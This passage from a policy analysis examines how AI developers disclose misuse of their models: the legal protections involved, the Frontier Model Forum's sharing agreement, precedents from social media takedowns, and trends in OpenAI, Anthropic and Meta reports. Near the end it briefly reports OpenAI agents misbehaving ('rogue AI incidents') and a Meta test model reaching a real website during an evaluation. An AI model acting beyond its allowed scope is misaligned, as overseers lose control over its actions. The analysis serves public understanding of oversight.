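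It is less clear whether the Act protects publication. It authorises sharing with any other "non-Federal entity", and a lawyer could argue that a company shares an indicator with all such entities when it posts it on its website. Even if that argument succeeded, it would cover only the indicators in a misuse report, and the examples in the federal guidance are technical, such as malware or suspicious web traffic. The protection probably would not extend to a statement that the model did most of the work, which would be the most useful part of the report to a plaintiff.

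The Act does not cover most other misuse. A person who plans a shooting with a chatbot is not threatening an information system, and neither is someone running a propaganda network from ordinary accounts. The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Distillation is harder to classify because it can involve thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but wants Congress to add distillation.

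The Act may expire this month. It has lapsed twice, first on 30 September 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A spending law of 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains, and another stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. Both parties support a long extension, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking one until Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies.

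The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Denis Calderone, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, said some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protection returned (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Neither gave figures, and both could be right, because members of an established alliance have contracts and habits that newcomers lack. Companies may also have expected Congress to renew the law retroactively, as it did.

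Public misuse reports did not stop when the law first expired. OpenAI published one a week later, in October 2025. This fits the narrow reading of the Act, under which it gave such reports little protection.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The largest American developers have also built their own channel for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

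The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement. These are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats to the models, including the people behind them and indicators of compromise; and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A recipient may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve its filters or detect misuse. It could not lawfully use a rival's warning to improve its products in other ways.

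The agreement clearly covers hackers who have stolen access to a model. It probably does not cover a propagandist or a violent user with an ordinary account, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. If OpenAI bans someone who threatens a former partner, nothing in the Forum's description suggests that Anthropic or Google will hear about it. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so a banned hacker can also move to a company outside the agreement. The Forum wants to add other developers.

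Frontier Model Forum members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but gives no counts, so outsiders cannot judge how often members share or whether one company supplies most of the information. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether a member that withholds information faces any consequence.

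A contract between companies cannot give them immunity. Even if it bars Google from publishing what Anthropic tells it, a court can still order either company to hand the information to a victim. The Forum warns that sharing declines quickly if participants fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or losing out to competitors. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from discouraging legitimate work on AI security.

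Antitrust worries are reasonable, because six competitors that meet to agree on which customers to reject could also use those meetings to limit competition. But an antitrust exemption would help only private sharing, since a company doesn't need one to publish a report on its own website.

### Whom would a safe harbour protect?

Proposals for an AI safe harbour mostly protect outsiders who examine a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection would have to avoid a "liability gap", in which a harmed person has nobody to sue.

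Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information and check companies' claims, including claims about deliberate misuse. Their proposal would not give immunity to a developer that publishes a misuse report, but the developer could still benefit from having the report checked. An auditor could confirm how many accounts the company reviewed and whether the published cases were representative. The auditor could then publish a summary and give the full findings to the board and sometimes to regulators. Brundage and colleagues concede that the highest levels of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible.

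The White House may be moving towards protection for developers themselves. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has called on agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. If that account is accurate, the policy would still let victims sue, and "critical incidents" would probably exclude most of the misuse that developers now disclose.

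| Measure | Private warnings | Published misuse reports | Lawsuits over the harm itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act, if Congress renews it | Protected if they concern hacking | Unclear; at most the technical indicators | No protection |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Permitted among six members, without immunity | Not covered | No protection |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Would protect auditors and researchers | Would not protect the developer's own reports | Aims to leave victims someone to sue |

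The existing protections therefore give a cautious developer a reason to share what it knows privately and publish less. Private warnings may reach defenders faster, but victims, voters and outside researchers do not receive them.

### Should developers get immunity for what they report?

The strongest objection to immunity is that it could leave victims without compensation. If a developer ignored repeated warnings about a violent user, and the law then protected the developer because it filed a report, the injured person would bear the losses caused by the developer's carelessness. This problem is worse for AI misuse than in most of the older schemes. A pilot who avoids a fine for flying at the wrong altitude has usually hurt nobody, and the aviation waiver does not cover accidents.

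Immunity would also weaken the incentive to prevent misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators of both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent harm. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Congress would have to pass any broad safe harbour, and some of its members want to increase developers' liability.

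The usual reply is that the law can protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes. Since 2005, for example, American hospitals have been able to send confidential safety analyses to specialised organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot use those analyses in court, but they can still get the patient's medical records and question the doctors. Similarly, under EU law, notifying the authorities of a software flaw does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability.

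The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of each plane crash, but federal law bars their use in lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can still sue the airline and prove their case with the underlying facts. Congress could similarly bar plaintiffs from using a developer's published misuse report as proof of negligence, while letting them demand the chat logs and internal messages behind it. The comparison is imperfect because the Board is neutral, while a developer chooses what to put in its own report.

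Barring misuse reports from trial would remove less of the developer's risk than it seems to. A report is most dangerous to a developer when a victim learns from it that there is somebody to sue, and the victim would still learn this if the report were barred. The law could also forbid plaintiffs to mention the report in a complaint, but some victims with valid claims would then have no other evidence with which to start a case. Lawmakers could compensate those victims another way, as Congress did for vaccine injuries in 1986 by funding payments from a tax on each dose, but deciding who counts as a victim of a chatbot would be much harder.

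Immunity may also reward minimal reporting. If any report earns protection, a company's lawyers will advise it to file a short, vague one on time. Experience with banks suggests they will also advise it to report almost everything, but experience with polluters suggests serious cases may still go unreported.

Attaching conditions to the protection could prevent some of this. A developer might qualify only if it described how the user got past its safeguards, acted promptly against the account, and reported before a journalist or the police asked about the case. It could lose protection if it acted recklessly or left out facts it knew. Following the EPA, lawmakers could give more protection to cases that a developer found through its own systematic searches than to those it learned about from somebody else. Somebody would have to check that developers met these conditions, which is another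 reason to combine a safe harbour with audits.

Lawmakers could also make legal protection conditional on publication. A developer might report misuse confidentially at once, then keep its protection only if it published an account within, say, a year, with exceptions for victims' privacy and active investigations. The confidential report would let the authorities act quickly, and the deadline would stop the developer from permanently substituting private disclosure for public disclosure.

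## Has voluntary misuse reporting grown or shrunk?

More AI developers now publish misuse reports than did in 2024, and the reports cover more kinds of harm, but they still leave out the cases most likely to lead to a lawsuit. No law requires the reports, so any developer could stop publishing them at any time. Social media companies began voluntarily exposing covert influence operations in 2017, and one of them has since stopped.

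### How social media companies began to report

Facebook made its first disclosure ten months after the 2016 US election, when people were asking whether Russians had bought political ads on the site. Stamos (2017), then the company's chief security officer, announced that Facebook had found about $100,000 of spending on roughly 3,000 ads, connected to about 470 fake accounts and pages. This first account covered only ads. At the end of October, just before hearings in Congress, Facebook estimated that unpaid posts from the Russian group behind the ads might have reached 126 million people.

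Twitter went further in October 2018 by releasing the posts themselves. The release covered more than 10 million tweets from nearly 4,000 accounts (Ferran, 2018, *Twitter releases 'motherlode' of data on alleged Russian, Iranian influence operations*). In a statement reproduced by ASPI, an Australian think tank, Twitter said it wanted to encourage "open research and investigation". It eventually released seven datasets on Russia alone.

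With this data, outsiders could check Twitter's conclusions. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes the work of the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she used to study such campaigns. The group published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Twitter could see login patterns and IP addresses, while the researchers could follow a campaign across several platforms. They found evidence to support Twitter's attribution in some cases but not others. Often they found that hardly anybody had noticed the propaganda. Six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of these got no likes.

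Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, made reporting routine. Meta's list of its threat disclosures has one entry for 2017, eight for 2018 and 23 for 2019. Facebook started with Russian interference in an American election, but by the end of 2019 it had also acted against Myanmar's military and exposed networks from India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where it risked offending governments and local politicians. *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics* (Peterson, 2022) reports that by December 2022 the company had disrupted more than 200 networks, two-thirds of which targeted people in their own country.

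Facebook's example shows that voluntary reporting can spread within a couple of years from cases that are convenient to disclose to cases that hurt the company. But the harm to Facebook was mainly political, because Section 230 shielded it from most lawsuits over users' posts. AI developers can't count on that protection, so their reporting may not expand in the same way.

### Why did Twitter stop when Meta carried on?

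Twitter gave researchers the midterm datasets on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. Little changed at first, and Musk even shared a post promoting the researchers' analysis, but the cooperation collapsed within months. By early 2024 X, formerly Twitter, had largely withdrawn from the industry's system for sharing information about influence networks, according to a Washington Post report that DiResta cites. Her group also found 81 accounts linked to China still active on X after Meta had identified them.

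The most direct explanation is that the company lost the investigators who would have found cases to publish. Most of Twitter's specialists in influence operations resigned or lost their jobs, according to HSToday's summary of a BBC investigation. X had about two dozen people working on election integrity when Musk took over. MediaPost's *X Cuts Election Integrity Staff, After Promising Expansion* reports that Musk responded to news of further cuts by accusing the team of undermining elections and adding, "Yeah, they're gone."

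Saving money was probably a secondary motive. X lost about half its advertising revenue after the takeover, and Musk cut staff across the company. But two dozen salaries are a small expense for a company that size, and Musk's stated complaint was about the team's politics.

Political attacks are a stronger explanation, especially for the researchers. From early 2023, Republicans in the House of Representatives investigated contacts between platforms, academics and officials, which they described as a censorship scheme. CJR's *How Politics Broke Content Moderation* (2024) blames Musk first and then the House. DiResta blames political pressure for the closure of the Stanford group, but she helped run one of the projects under investigation and is not a neutral witness. The investigations also covered Meta, which kept publishing, so political attacks alone were not enough to stop a company that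 wanted to continue.

Lawsuits reduced the leads platforms received from the government more than they reduced platforms' willingness to publish reports. In 2023 a federal judge restricted officials' contacts with platforms in a case brought by Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals. That autumn, Meta wrote that the US government had stopped warning it about foreign election interference. The Supreme Court rejected the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The case was about government pressure to remove posts, and no platform was penalised in it for publishing a report.

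Public pressure also seems to have weakened as the 2016 election receded. The fall in entries on Meta's list, from 19 for 2021 to nine for 2022 and three for 2025, is weak evidence of this, because much of it came from Meta combining separate posts into monthly, then quarterly, then half-yearly reports. In August 2025 Meta announced that it was changing the format, and it published no report between May and December of that year.

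Meta's threat reports have become longer and cover more kinds of threat. The *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) described three influence networks and gave an update on a fourth, and its appendix began on page 10. The *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) added fraud and threats involving AI, and the *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) added drug cartels and apps that make fake nude images. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers five kinds of threat in more than 50 pages. Meta still publishes indicators of compromise for other researchers.

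It is harder to tell whether Meta now exposes fewer influence networks. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an independent database, counts 214 operations in 71 of Meta's reports up to the end of 2025. That is barely more than the 200 networks Meta had counted by December 2022, so the two totals must be based on different definitions.

In late summer 2026, X announced its first public takedown in years. It had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. DiResta notes that X did not reveal how many people engaged with the accounts or what the rest were doing. OpenAI had described what looks like part of the same network nearly three months earlier, in much more detail. X resumed publishing takedowns when the propaganda targeted AI data centres, which its sister company xAI depends on. A State Department official praised the announcement,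 although the same administration had treated earlier work of this kind as censorship.

Twitter and Meta faced the same Congress and the same courts. The clearest difference between them was that Twitter's new owner did not want the work done. One person can therefore end a voluntary practice quickly, even after years of regular reports.

### Are AI developers publishing more?

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
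|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had ever reported misuse of their models | 2 | 4 | At least 5 |
| OpenAI's reports | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic's reports | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Kinds of misuse that first appeared | State-linked hacking, covert influence | Scams, extortion, job fraud, surveillance | Biology, conventional weapons, distillation |

The newest publisher is Meta, which in August 2026 released what it called early observations about hackers' use of its chatbot, Meta AI. Over about a month, nearly 92% of the prompts its filter flagged were requests for help developing exploits, while only 1% were requests for help evading detection. Meta inferred that most of these users were still building tools and had not yet attacked anybody. Its breakdown omits the number of flagged prompts, so readers can't tell how large the problem is.

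OpenAI doubled its number of reports in 2026, but it did not clearly disclose more cases. Besides its reports on influence operations, it published *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) in July and, according to its *Security* page, a distillation case on 30 September. Most of the new reports cover only one or two cases. OpenAI described about 14 cases in the six 2026 reports, compared with at least 13 in its first two reports of 2025 alone.

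Anthropic continued to publish three reports a year but included far more cases in them. Its 2025 reports contained 15 cases, and its September 2026 report alone contains 44. Malpedia, an outside catalogue of malware and hacking groups, shows the same change. Its entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists one group for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for the September 2026 report.

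Both companies now give more detail per case, though the increase has been uneven. In September Anthropic named the malware used by one group of suspected Russian spies, counted more than 20 organisations they had targeted and explained how they used AI at each stage. OpenAI gave most cases in its February 2026 report three or four pages, and the two cases in its June report about five and seven. For its August report on a Russian campaign, it checked 36 articles on a fake institute's website and found that 34 were copies. Journalists could follow up because OpenAI had named the institute. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites researchers who said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

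OpenAI was less open about the Cambodian scam network it described in July. It estimated from the scammers' messages that they might have contacted hundreds of people, but it gave the indicators only to authorities and industry partners. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have released anything like Twitter's archives. Outsiders can search for the websites and accounts a developer names, but they can't read the banned users' prompts to judge how much the model helped.

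### Did particular events change what developers publish?

Four events in the past year could have changed developers' behaviour. The first was criticism of Anthropic's November 2025 report for its lack of detail. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic added indicators of compromise and tried to measure how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. These changes match the complaints, which is slightly stronger evidence of influence than timing alone, but Anthropic has not said that it was responding to critics.

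The Tumbler Ridge revelations of February 2026 had a documented effect on OpenAI's referrals, and the company later promised a regular Community Safety Report. Its ordinary misuse reports have not changed in the same way, and the five it has published since February cover propaganda, scams and distillation.

OpenAI published four misuse reports in the four months after Florida sued it in June, a faster rate than before. This is weak evidence that the lawsuit didn't discourage disclosure. A lawyer would most want to suppress cases of violent users, but OpenAI wasn't publishing those before the lawsuit, so their number could not fall. OpenAI also released its first quarterly count of police referrals 16 days after eight more states sued in October. Timing is the only evidence that the lawsuits either encouraged or discouraged disclosure.

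Timing is also the only evidence that Anthropic's stock market listing affected its reports. The company published its 44 cases about six weeks before its filing became public. A lawyer might well advise a company to disclose bad news before selling shares, but Anthropic had not published a large collection of cases for a year and may have been due for one. It is too early to look for a change since the listing.

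### What else leads developers to publish?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

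The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so, and the White House set up no way to check.

The commitments probably did more for private sharing than for public reports. One asked companies to share information with governments and each other about risks and attempts to get around safeguards, and the biggest developers founded the Frontier Model Forum within days of signing. Another asked for public reports on models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. None of the 30 questions, which use the commitments' own wording, is about publishing cases of misuse. Developers that publish such cases are doing more than they promised and could stop without breaking the commitments. Anthropic separately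 says that it publishes "regular reports", but not how often.

Competition to look responsible may explain some of the growth. Each new company that publishes makes the silence of the others more noticeable, and OpenAI released its distillation case 20 days after Anthropic named seven Chinese developers. However, a company can look responsible by exposing foreign spies and business rivals, without publishing cases that could get it sued.

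The effect of staff is easier to trace. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Stamos had argued inside Facebook for disclosing more about Russian activity. Ben Nimmo moved from Meta to OpenAI, which now rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale he devised. Investigators seem to have brought the habit of publishing their findings with them from social media companies to AI companies. Twitter's history suggests that AI companies would not keep publishing for long if these investigators left.

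Governments also create demand for reports, as Congress did for Facebook's and Canada did for OpenAI's. But officials can lose interest in the reports or turn against them, as U.S. officials did after 2022.

### Are the costliest cases becoming public?

Developers have recently become more open about misbehaviour by their own models, which is distinct from misuse but at least as embarrassing. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). That is more than the number of misuse cases it published all year. In its August threat report, Meta mentioned separately from its account of misuse that a test version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model had interacted with a real website during an evaluation.

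Embarrassment alone therefore does not stop these companies from publishing. But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack on Hugging Face secret, while it could easily say nothing about a user who planned to attack a former partner.

Misuse reporting has grown since 2024. More companies publish reports, and the reports cover more kinds of harm and, for the most part, give more detail. The evidence does not show similar growth in reporting of the most damaging cases. The reports still leave out cases of ordinary users who threatened or attacked somebody they knew. The closest are reports of scams whose victims lost money, but OpenAI has published those since early 2025 and keeps the victims anonymous. The main change is that OpenAI now publishes a total for its referrals to police.

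OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could contain the first published examples of violent users. Such a change would have a precedent, since Facebook moved from reporting on Russian propagandists to reporting on Myanmar's generals in about a year. But OpenAI promised the report under pressure after Tumbler Ridge. Other developers have not faced that pressure, and none appears to have made a similar promise.
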